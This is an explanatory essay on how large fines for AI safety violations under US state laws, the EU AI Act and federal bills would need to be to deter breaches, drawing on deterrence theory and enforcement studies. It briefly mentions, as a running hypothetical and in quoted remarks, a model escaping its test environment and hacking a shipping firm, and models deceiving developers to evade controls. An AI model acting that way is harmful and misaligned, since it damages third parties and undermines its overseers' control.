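# How Large Penalties for AI Safety Violations Should Be When Harms Are Diffuse or Catastrophic

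## AI safety violations and what the law charges for them

A company commits an AI safety violation when it breaches a legal duty meant to reduce the risk from its artificial intelligence models, such as a duty to publish a safety plan and follow it, or to report an accident to the state within a set number of days. The company can be penalized even if no one is harmed. California and New York adopted the first American laws of this kind in late 2025, Illinois followed in July 2026, and members of Congress have proposed several federal bills. The European Union set its own rules, with much larger fines, in the AI Act of 2024.

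American penalties are small relative to the revenue of the biggest AI companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). At that rate, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation of its frontier AI law equals a little over ten minutes of sales.

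The comparison does not show whether the fine is too small, because a penalty deters a company when its expected cost exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. A company may gain almost nothing by filing a form late, but it could gain much more by skipping two months of safety testing before a release.

The right penalty is hard to determine when harm is diffuse or catastrophic. Diffuse harm is spread over so many people, or is so hard to trace, that few victims sue. If a flawed chatbot costs ten million users five dollars each, the total is $50 million, but hardly anyone will go to court over five dollars. Catastrophic harm is concentrated and enormous. Recent AI laws set the threshold at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Harm above that threshold has no upper limit and can exceed everything the responsible company owns.

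### Who has duties, and what they are

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later training such as fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses the same two thresholds.

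A large developer's main duty in California is to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds that the company considers worrying, the security of its model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. Every frontier developer, large or small, must also publish a transparency report with each new model and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

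Illinois shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours and adds a yearly audit by an outside party with no financial interest in the developer. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no such requirement. Otherwise the three laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard.

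None of these duties sets how safe a model has to be. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state holds it to what it wrote. This approach followed California Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for certain harms. Later state bills dropped some of its most disputed provisions, including that liability, and concentrated on transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

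### Fines, damages, orders and sentences

Suppose a developer is testing a new model when it escapes its test environment and breaks into the network of an unrelated shipping firm, costing the firm $20 million. When she announced a federal bill in November 2026, Representative Sara Jacobs complained about companies whose models break out of tests and hack other firms (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The law has four main ways of responding to such a case, which differ in who pays whom and what the victim or the state has to prove.

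A fine, which American statutes call a civil penalty, goes to the government. Illinois pays the money into a fund that its Attorney General runs, and the shipping firm receives none of it. Fines under the new AI laws are act-based, meaning they apply to conduct, such as failing to file a report or breaking a promise in the framework, even if nobody lost money.

Damages go to the victim, who has to sue for them, and they normally equal the victim's loss, which here is $20 million. Because damages are a harm-based penalty, a developer that takes a reckless risk but causes no harm pays no damages.

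An order requires a developer to do something or to stop doing something. Courts issue orders called injunctions, and some agencies can issue their own. An order doesn't require the developer to pay anything, but it can cost far more than a fine. With sales of $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $137 million a day, and an order suspending the models behind most of those sales would put most of that sum at risk every day it lasted.

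A criminal sentence requires a prosecutor, proof beyond a reasonable doubt and usually a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or willfulness. A court can fine a convicted company but can imprison only people.

Much of the argument about AI liability is over whether damages should be based on negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused regardless of how careful it was. Suppose the developer in the example can show that it isolated the test network the way every competitor does, and that the model found a route out that no one had foreseen. A court applying negligence might well award the shipping firm nothing, whereas under strict liability the firm would recover its $20 million. The two rules differ most in fields where nobody yet agrees on what reasonable care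 means, as is currently the case in frontier AI.

The new state laws bear on that question indirectly, because a plaintiff can present a developer's published framework in court as a record of what the developer considered careful. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risk, but it created no duty of due care and no penalty for failing to take it.

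### The amounts

New York's maximum penalties fell by 90% between the bill's passage and its signing. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, her office announced new maximums of $1 million and $3 million. Illinois then adopted the same maximums, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that they are in the version Governor JB Pritzker signed. California has a single cap of $1 million, and the codified text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) matches the original.

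The tripling of fines for repeat offenders goes back at least to SB 1047. For violations that caused or imminently threatened serious harm, that bill would have allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million.

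Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for providers with turnover of €500 million or less, and it rises with turnover above that. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently committed an offense, such as breaching the Act's duties on these models or refusing to give the Commission documents, information or access to a model.

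This section also includes one federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, because its penalty amounts are public. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors. It would have imposed daily penalties, in amounts listed in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The last column of the table expresses each maximum penalty in terms of OpenAI's reported pace of sales.

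| Law or bill | Maximum | Who enforces it | From when | Equivalent at $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General | January 2026 | About 10 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State Attorney General | January 2027 | About 10 and 32 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315, general penalty | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State Attorney General | January 2027; framework and audit duties January 2028 | About 10 and 32 minutes |
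| Illinois SB 315, missing or false disclosure statement | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees | State emergency management agency | January 2027 | Under one second for each day |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | August 2, 2026 | About 11 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (proposal) | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General and participating state Attorneys General | Not law | About 10 minutes for each day |
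| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order (proposal) | $10 million per violation per day; willful breach a crime | Federal government | Not law | About 1 hour 45 minutes for each day |

How large a fixed penalty looks when converted into hours of sales depends on the company's revenue. For a developer that only just crosses California's revenue threshold of $500 million, $1 million is more than 17 hours of sales. Revenue is also a rough measure because it doesn't reflect whether a company makes a profit or what it stood to gain from the breach.

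As of early December 2026, two of these fining powers are in force. California's Attorney General has had one since January, and the European Commission gained the other in August, so any enforcement record covers at most eleven months in California and four in the EU. Under the Act's original timetable, models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which further limits the Commission's early targets.

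### What the state penalties reach

A maximum per violation means little until one knows what a violation is, and here the state texts leave some surprising gaps.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and to avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause applies only to a *large* frontier developer. If a company with $400 million of revenue trains a model above the computing threshold and hides an incident, it breaks the law, but the Attorney General cannot collect a penalty under that clause. The Illinois General Assembly copied this structure in its general penalty. The legislators may have meant to spare start-ups, but a company can raise and spend billions on training before it has much revenue. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 addressed this by counting spending as well as revenue. Its "large" tier begins at $50 million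 of revenue combined with $1 billion of AI-related development spending, measured over 36 months, and its "very large" tier begins at $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively.

SB 53 has no daily rate and does not define a violation, so if a developer left its framework unpublished for sixty days, the Attorney General and a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or sixty. In Illinois, a developer could argue with some force for the lower count, because the legislature wrote a daily charge for a missing disclosure statement but left it out of the general penalty. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the same sixty days could have cost the developer up to $60 million.

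Both states let the penalty depend on "the severity of the violation" but provide no scale for measuring it. The maximum does not rise with the harm. In California, a company that fails to report an incident that killed 60 people faces the same $1 million maximum as one that never published its framework.

Developers also partly set the standard they must meet, because they write the framework and commit a violation if they don't follow it. This gives them a reason to promise less. California limits this somewhat by requiring the framework to address all ten topics and requiring a developer that materially changes it to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Even so, a vague framework is hard to violate. Beginning in 2028, outside auditors will check whether companies have complied with the framework requirements in Illinois's Act, which should at least make breaches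 easier to find.

The duty to report a "critical safety incident" is narrower than the phrase suggests. In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. The break-in at the shipping firm probably does not qualify either, because nobody was hurt and $20 million is a fiftieth of the catastrophic threshold. The developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, the developer would owe no fine for staying silent, unless it had promised broader reporting in its own framework.

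Federal drafters have taken the opposite approach. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, did not require actual harm for a critical incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, although it left out deception by the model. The summary of the July FRONTIER Act lists unauthorized access to model weights without mentioning injury, and it also includes deception.

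The widest gap is that SB 53 contains no penalty for causing a catastrophe. A developer that follows its framework, publishes its reports and notifies the state on time owes California nothing under this statute, even if its model then contributes to a thousand deaths. Any payment would come through other law, mainly as damages. California and Illinois both keep that route open by providing that their statutes' duties do not limit rights or remedies under existing law. The Illinois Act creates no private right of action, however, so a victim cannot sue merely because the developer violated it.

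### What Congress has before it

The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would have set a minimum fine, whereas the state laws set a maximum. Developers would have owed at least $1 million for each day they deployed a covered system without meeting the terms of a federal evaluation program, according to ObjectSecurity's summary. The Great American AI Act draft proposed $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act followed a month later with a daily rate. The proposals tend to use $1 million as the base amount and differ mostly in what they multiply it by.

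The larger disagreement is over who may stop a model. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A company that ignored a final order for all 90 days would face a penalty of up to $900 million for a single continuing violation, and also criminal liability if it acted willfully. At its reported pace, OpenAI would sell about $12 billion of services over the same period.

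Those sums come from the July text. Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte formally signing on, and two more proposals had appeared by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and give the government power to block a dangerous model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under this kind of licensing, the sanction for falling short is a delayed or lost release, which affects a company well before any fine. The revised FRONTIER Act is at the less strict end, with no binding federal safety standards.

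The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed internally or externally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. When Jacobs's office announced the outline, it said violations would carry civil penalties but did not give an amount.

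In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for permission to block a model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that nothing in the draft directs the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. Hashim writes as a critic, but he also describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch, and requiring a judge's approval is a safeguard against arbitrary suspensions. It would also delay an order when one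 is most urgent. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language overriding state law.

That language matters for fines because a federal statute can override state ones. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State Attorneys General could have enforced the federal penalties instead. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would displace stronger state laws. If one of them passed as written, a developer could face both state and federal penalties for the same lapse.

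### Liability for what a model does

Fines and federal orders don't help the shipping firm recover its $20 million loss. It needs someone to sue, and ordinary law fits its case badly. A person who breaks into a network is liable because he meant to do it. When a model breaks in during a test, no one may have intended it, so the firm is left to argue that the developer was careless.

AB 316, a 2025 amendment to California's Civil Code, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not make liability strict, so the plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, including, in a negligence suit, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care.

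Two federal proposals would go further. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October, aims to make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents harm them. (An agent is a model that acts on its own, such as by running software or sending messages, rather than only answering questions.) The draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which Hashim and colleagues call "an ambitious liability regime".

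How ambitious the draft is depends on whether a developer can defend itself by proving reasonable care. If it can't, and is liable simply because its model did the damage, the rule is strict liability and the shipping firm wins. If it can, the draft mainly spares the victim the problem of intent, and the firm must still argue about how well the test network was isolated. Either way, the rule would cover accidents far below the $1 billion line, which the catastrophic-risk statutes mostly ignore. It would do less for harm spread thinly over millions of people, because each of them would still have to find it worthwhile to sue.

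The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof for people suing over harm from AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Their discussion comes amid renewed calls for legislation after incidents with AI agents, some of which happened during testing.

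Europe does have a revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of negligence. But only natural persons can claim under it, for losses such as injury, damage to private property or destroyed personal data. A European shipping firm like the one above would have no claim.

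## How deterrence theory sizes a fine

Economists have a standard way of checking whether a maximum fine, such as California's $1 million, is large enough. It comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. The essay proposes that people break the law when doing so benefits them more than the alternatives would, not because their basic motives differ from anyone else's. Becker meant this to cover both murder and tax evasion, but it is easier to believe of a company, which has a finance department to calculate whether a violation would be profitable.

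### The basic rule

Suppose that breaking a rule is worth *g* to a developer, that the state catches and fines offenders with probability *p*, and that the fine is *f*. A developer that breaks the rule keeps *g* in any case and pays *f* only some of the time, so on average it comes out ahead by *g* − *pf*. If it cares only about averages, which economists call being risk-neutral, it complies when

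*pf* > *g*

This gives the smallest fine that works, which isn't necessarily the right one. To find the right one, bring in the people who suffer from the breach. If the breach does expected harm *h* to others, the developer should face *h* as a cost of its own, much as it faces its electricity bill. Setting *pf* equal to *h* gives

*f* = *h*/*p*

The factor 1/*p* is the deterrence multiplier. It makes up for all the times the offender gets away with it.

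Suppose a developer is considering skipping two months of safety tests that it promised in its published framework. Skipping them adds a 2 percent chance of a $10 billion accident, for an expected harm of $200 million, and the state would detect the violation and win its case one time in five. The multiplier is therefore five, and the fine should be $1 billion. The developer then faces an expected fine of $200 million and skips the tests only if doing so is worth more than that. If the state left out the multiplier and charged $200 million, the expected fine would be only $40 million. The developer would then profit from skipping the tests even if it gained only $41 million by doing so, while others bore the $200 million in expected harm.

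The developer in this example owes the fine for skipping the tests, even if no accident follows, so the calculation starts from the expected harm rather than the full $10 billion. Becker also wanted offenders to cover the cost of catching them, but that cost is small next to $200 million of harm.

A risk-neutral company responds only to *pf*, the probability of being caught multiplied by the fine, so the state can halve its chance of catching offenders, double its fines and get the same deterrence for less money. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning implies that the state should employ hardly any inspectors and impose enormous fines. Becker thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with low odds of capture. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when penalties are so severe. Fines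 are also limited by a company's wealth, since a court cannot collect more than the company has.

### Charging for the harm or stripping the gain

A fine of *h*/*p* leaves room for breaches that do more good than harm. For example, a developer might file an incident report two days late because the engineers who would write it are busy containing a runaway model. If the delay harms almost no one, the fine should be small enough that the developer still puts containment first.

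Some conduct, such as lying to the state about catastrophic risk, is never acceptable, so the fine should always make it unprofitable. The state can set such a fine without estimating the harm, by making it somewhat larger than *g*/*p*, the developer's gain divided by the probability of being caught. If hiding an incident saves a developer $30 million and the state uncovers one such case in five, any fine above $150 million is enough.

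American law bases some penalties on the victim's harm and others on the violator's gain, according to *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993). Courts in private lawsuits generally charge for the victim's loss, while one federal pollution statute sets the penalty at no less than the economic value of delaying compliance. If courts had perfect information, the choice would hardly matter for wrongful conduct, because either kind of fine would stop any breach whose harm exceeds its gain. But courts make mistakes, and mistakes in estimating gain are much more damaging than mistakes in estimating harm.

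A fine equal to the offender's gain fails to deter if the court underestimates that gain even slightly. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an act brings the offender $1,000, but the court estimates the gain at $950. The offender commits the act, pays $950 and keeps $50, whether the victim loses $2,000 or $200,000. If the court based the fine on the harm instead, it could badly underestimate the harm and still charge more than $1,000.

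They measured the difference using an imaginary population of a million people, whose possible gains and harms each range from $1 to $100. They assumed that people know in advance how the court will err, and defined welfare as the gains minus the harms from the acts people commit. When the court could misjudge either quantity by at most $1, welfare fell 32 percent short of the ideal under liability based on gain and less than 1 percent short under liability based on harm. When the court could misjudge harm by up to $25 but gain still by at most $1, the shortfalls were 35 percent under liability based on gain and 4 percent under liability based on harm.

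Suppose, for example, that the developer saves $50 million by skipping the tests and causes $200 million in expected harm. A fine based on harm would still make the breach unprofitable if the court underestimated the harm by almost 75 percent, whereas a fine based on gain would fail to do so if the court underestimated the gain by even a dollar.

However, this result depends on errors in estimating harm staying within bounds, and for catastrophic AI risk they may not. One competent expert might say that skipping the tests adds a 1 in 100 chance of the $10 billion accident, and another might say 1 in 100,000. The expected harm is $100 million by the first estimate and $100,000 by the second. If the court believes the second expert, it will set the fine at $500,000, which won't deter a developer that stands to save $50 million. The developer's gain is easier to estimate because it appears in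 the company's own budgets, release schedules and sales forecasts.

Polinsky and Shavell suggested fixing this by charging the gain plus a margin large enough to cover a likely underestimate. A fine of twice the estimated gain, divided by *p*, still deters if the true gain is less than double the estimate. They liked this variant partly because smaller sums should make litigation cheaper. According to figures they cited, legal fees and related expenses in American lawsuits over injuries not caused by car accidents came to nearly a dollar for every dollar the defendant had to pay.

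A frontier developer's fine is better based on harm where someone can measure it, as with the $20 million that the hacked shipping firm lost. Where the harm is a remote catastrophe and the law is meant to prevent every breach, the better base is the developer's gain plus a wide margin. Both need the multiplier, because a state that recovered exactly the offender's gain in one case out of five would leave the offender four-fifths of its profit on average.

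### What the sums in force can deter

Multiplying a maximum fine by *p* gives the largest gain that the fine can outweigh. The table shows this figure for three values of *p*. The European row assumes turnover of $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's reported pace of sales.

| Maximum fine | State succeeds 1 time in 20 | 1 time in 5 | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation in New York and Illinois) | $50,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |
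| $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) | $150,000 | $600,000 | $3 million |
| $1 million a day for 90 days (July 2026 FRONTIER Act, a proposal) | $4.5 million | $18 million | $90 million |
| 3% of $50 billion turnover (EU) | $75 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion |

The laws are too new for anyone to know which column is right. The choice of column doesn't matter for a late form, because a $1 million fine is ample even if the chance of being caught is low.

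But if a company with sales of $50 billion a year skipped two months of tests, and the early release lifted sales by just 1 percent for those 60 days, it would bring in about $82 million more. Sales aren't profit, but a $1 million fine is so much smaller that collecting it every time wouldn't close the gap. Of the sums in the table, only the European one clearly exceeds $82 million when the state succeeds one time in five.

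In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that courts often treat breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence, so a developer that breaches one and then hurts someone faces damages as well as a fine. They think this liability matters most where regulators have trouble detecting breaches, which is also where the multiplier would need to be largest. Liability does little to deter breaches that happen to hurt no one.

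The gain from a violation also varies with competition. A month's head start is worth most when a rival is about to release something similar. Van der Merwe and his coauthors also worry that one careless developer can weaken the incentives of the others. If a legislature bases its fine on the gains in a year with little competition, the fine may be too small when developers are racing each other.

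#### Daily fines

A daily fine grows with the length of the breach, as does the gain from many breaches, so a daily rate is a reasonable stand-in for gain. The fine then deters only if its expected daily cost exceeds the daily gain. A fine of $1 million a day with a one-in-five chance of collection costs $200,000 a day on average. A breach that earns $250,000 a day therefore stays profitable however long it lasts, even though the total fine keeps growing.

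The daily rate deters more when the company can't hide the violation. If a developer kept a model on public sale despite a federal suspension, someone would almost certainly notice, so *p* would be close to one and the expected fine would be nearly the full $10 million a day in the July FRONTIER Act. But if the suspended models earned more than that each day after running costs, the threat of prosecution would have to provide the remaining deterrence.

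How long a violation lasts is a poor measure of the harm it does. At $1 million a day, a developer could owe $90 million for publishing its framework 90 days late but only $1 million for releasing a dangerous model for a single day, long enough for someone to copy its weights.

#### Percentages of turnover

Becker rejected tying fines to an offender's means. He argued that if the aim is to reduce the total loss from offenses, the fine should depend on the harm, so a rich offender should pay no more than a poor one for the same harm. He quoted the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who disagreed and wanted each offense to cost a set share of the offender's fortune.

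The AI Act follows Bentham in tying maximum fines to turnover, which can look odd. If a developer with turnover of €50 billion and another with €500 million release equally dangerous models, their maximum fines are €1.5 billion and €15 million, even though the harm may be identical. Revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is, particularly for catastrophic risk.

Turnover works better as a proxy for gain, because a head start is worth more to a company with more customers. It also partly tracks diffuse harm, since a flaw in a popular chatbot reaches more people. The proxy fails for a company that earns most of its money from something other than AI, such as search advertising, because the fine would include a percentage of that revenue too.

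Unlike a fixed sum, a fine set as a percentage of revenue doesn't need to be updated. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) left its maximum penalties unchanged from 1990 until August 2016, when a new law made it raise them by 78 percent to catch up with inflation. A fixed AI fine could become outdated much sooner, because the leading developers' revenue grows far faster than prices do.

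### Keeping something in reserve for worse breaches

A fine has to discourage breaches, but it should also give a company that is going to commit one a reason to choose a less harmful kind. Economists call this marginal deterrence. A flat fine doesn't provide it, because the company owes the same amount however much harm the breach does.

Suppose a developer can skip one safety test, which saves $2 million and causes $5 million in expected harm, or skip all of them, which saves $10 million and causes $200 million. The state penalizes one breach in five and charges $20 million for either kind, so the expected fine is $4 million. On average, skipping one test loses the developer $2 million, while skipping all of them gains it $6 million. The flat fine therefore deters the smaller breach but leaves the larger one profitable.

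Under the rule *f* = *h*/*p*, the fines would be $25 million and $1 billion, and neither breach would be profitable. A legislature could instead fine either breach $1 billion. That would stop a developer that plans ahead, but one that had already skipped a single test, through carelessness or a misreading of the law, would have nothing more to lose by skipping the others.

California's $1 million cap creates the same problem at a lower level, because once a breach is bad enough to draw the maximum, a court can't impose a larger fine for a worse one. Daily fines preserve some marginal deterrence, because a company can always limit the total by stopping sooner.

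### Charging less for a confession

Large fines also make it expensive for developers to admit violations. Suppose a developer has broken a rule that carries a $1 million fine and must now report an incident that would reveal the breach. Failing to report carries another $1 million fine. If the developer reports, it pays $1 million for certain. If it stays silent and the state has a one-in-five chance of finding out, it pays $400,000 on average, a fifth of the combined $2 million, so staying silent is cheaper than reporting.

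The state could fix this by raising the fine for concealment above $4 million. At $4 million, the two fines would total $5 million, and one-fifth of that is the $1 million that honesty costs. But the fine for concealment must rise with the original fine. If the fine for the breach were $1 billion, the fine for hiding it would have to exceed $4 billion.

The other fix is a discount for offenders who report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) adds self-reporting to the standard model and shows two advantages. The state saves money because it doesn't have to track down the offenders who come forward, and those offenders face a certain payment instead of an uncertain one.

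In the $1 billion example, the state could charge slightly less than $200 million to a developer that confesses. That is just below the average cost of keeping quiet, so the developer has a small reason to come forward and no new reason to break the rule. A separate fine for concealment would allow a somewhat higher charge. If the state forgave confessors entirely, a developer could break the rule and pay nothing by confessing.

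The discount for confessing should also shrink as the state gets closer to discovering the violation itself. Once an investigation is under way, the chance of a fine is higher than one in five, and a confession is much less useful to the state. This matters in frontier AI, where many incidents happen inside a company's own systems and the company may be the only one that knows about them.

### Fines that are too large

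A fine above *h*/*p* can discourage conduct that does more good than harm. Polinsky and Shavell argue that under strict liability, if everyone who causes harm must give up their whole gain, however careful they were, people will avoid even acts whose benefits far exceed the damage. An AI developer, for example, could shelve a useful medical model because any accident with it would wipe out the profit.

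The usual reply is that safety duties cost little compared with the harm they prevent, and that a developer can avoid the fine by complying, without giving up the model. Suppose writing a framework, following it and filing reports costs $5 million and prevents $200 million of expected harm. If a violator has a one-in-five chance of being fined, any fine above $25 million makes complying cheaper than violating. Setting the fine at $1 billion instead would do little harm, because a developer that complies never pays it.

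This reply works well for clear duties, but it is weaker when a developer can't be sure that it has complied. If courts wrongly found 1 compliant developer in 50 to be in breach, a $1 billion fine would cost compliant developers an average of $20 million each, and they would spend more on looking careful. Larger fines also give developers more reason to keep their frameworks vague.

Some safety duties are burdensome. Holding back a release for two months of tests delays both the developer's revenue and the model's benefits to users. In such cases, a fine near *h*/*p* has the advantage of leaving the developer free to go ahead when the losses from delay would exceed the expected harm from release. But the fine works only as well as the state's estimate of the risk, which is poor for catastrophes.

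### Whether certainty or severity matters more

Becker's model predicts that a risk-neutral offender responds equally to a 10 percent rise in the chance of punishment and a 10 percent rise in the fine. An offender who likes risk responds more to the chance, and one who dislikes it responds more to the fine. Becker cited studies of seven felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. A big company that spreads its risks over many projects might be closer to risk-neutral than a burglar.

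Evidence from firms suggests that actual penalties work better than the general threat of an inspection. A systematic review by the Institute for Work and Health found strong evidence that citations and penalties reduce the frequency or severity of workplace injuries, but mixed evidence on the general threat of an inspection (reported in Claims Journal, 2015).

Studies of pollution support the same conclusion. An early version of Shimshack and Ward's work (2002) found that fines significantly reduced illegal discharges, while milder enforcement actions did substantially less and additional inspections had only a weak effect. In the final study, which covered pulp and paper mills, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine cut the statewide rate of water pollution violations by about two-thirds in the following year. They attributed this to the regulator's reputation, since managers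 at other plants learned from the fine that the agency was serious.

Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, reviewed this literature and concluded that enforcement reduces emissions as well as violations. The Regulatory Review's *Increasing Enforcement to Reduce Pollution* highlights a finding, cited by Gray, that steel mills that had faced federal enforcement in the previous two years were 32 percent more likely to comply than other mills. Regulators don't choose their targets at random, so a raw comparison like that could overstate or understate the effect of enforcement.

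The legal maximum seems to matter too. According to Shimshack and Ward (2008), an earlier study by Stafford showed that hazardous-waste violations fell after the maximum penalty increased. This is the closest parallel to a legislature setting a maximum of $1 million or $10 million in an AI bill, though hazardous waste is an older field with an established inspectorate.

Earnhart and Friesen (2014) compare certainty and severity most directly in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*. They followed 508 large American chemical plants from 1995 to 2001, using the plants' own regular reports of how much solid waste they released into water. They measured compliance as the ratio of actual to permitted discharge, which averaged 0.32, so most plants were well within the legal limit. They compared each plant with itself over time, looking at how often federal authorities had imposed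 fines and other costly sanctions and how large those sanctions were.

Raising either the likelihood or the size of sanctions cut pollution when enforcement was strong but tended to increase it when enforcement was weak. Under strong enforcement, likelihood had the greater effect. More frequent sanctions against *other* plants were associated with significantly more pollution in 70 percent of observations and significantly less in only 10 percent. Larger sanctions against other plants were associated with less pollution in 31 percent of observations and never with significantly more.

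Earnhart and Friesen offer an explanation that Becker's model leaves out. Some managers obey the law because they think they should, and a small penalty may lead them to calculate instead that breaking the rule is worthwhile. Managers may also relax after a neighbor is fined because they think the risk of a fine has passed.

The finding needs some caution because it appeared under only one of three measures of enforcement, though it was the one Earnhart and Friesen had expected to be best. Under the other two, neither the likelihood nor the size of fines had a detectable effect. The version published in *Land Economics* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2023) kept the same conclusion. A separate paper, *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (Friesen and Earnhart, 2012), found that regulated facilities responded equally to the size and the likelihood of fines, as risk-neutral companies should.

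If the evidence from chemical plants applies to AI, small and rare fines could be counterproductive, and a state that wants to deter costly breaches should raise both the fine and the chance of collecting it. The comparison is limited, though, because hundreds of plants can learn the odds of being fined by watching one another, while the handful of frontier developers may have only a single fine to learn from for years.

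So it matters how widely news of a fine travels. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about inspections that ended in fines above a threshold of about $40,000, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity, since facilities just above and just below it are much alike. A single press release improved other facilities' compliance as much as 210 additional inspections would have. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, violations fell 73 percent at other companies within about three miles, compared with 48 percent at a facility that OSHA had itself inspected.

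The effect appeared only where employers faced a threat of union action, and Johnson's evidence suggests they were trying to avoid a costly response from their workers. Frontier developers compete for a small pool of researchers who can easily leave, so bad publicity might hurt them too. The OSHA results can't show whether it would, since they come from employers whose own workers were the people at risk.

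## What loss-based sentencing tables get wrong

Since 1987, federal criminal law has had a scale for measuring how severe an offense was, which the California and Illinois AI laws lack. For fraud, theft and property damage, courts use a loss table, which raises the punishment in steps as the amount of money lost increases. A legislature that wanted AI penalties to rise with the harm could easily copy this method, and nearly forty years of cases show how it works in practice.

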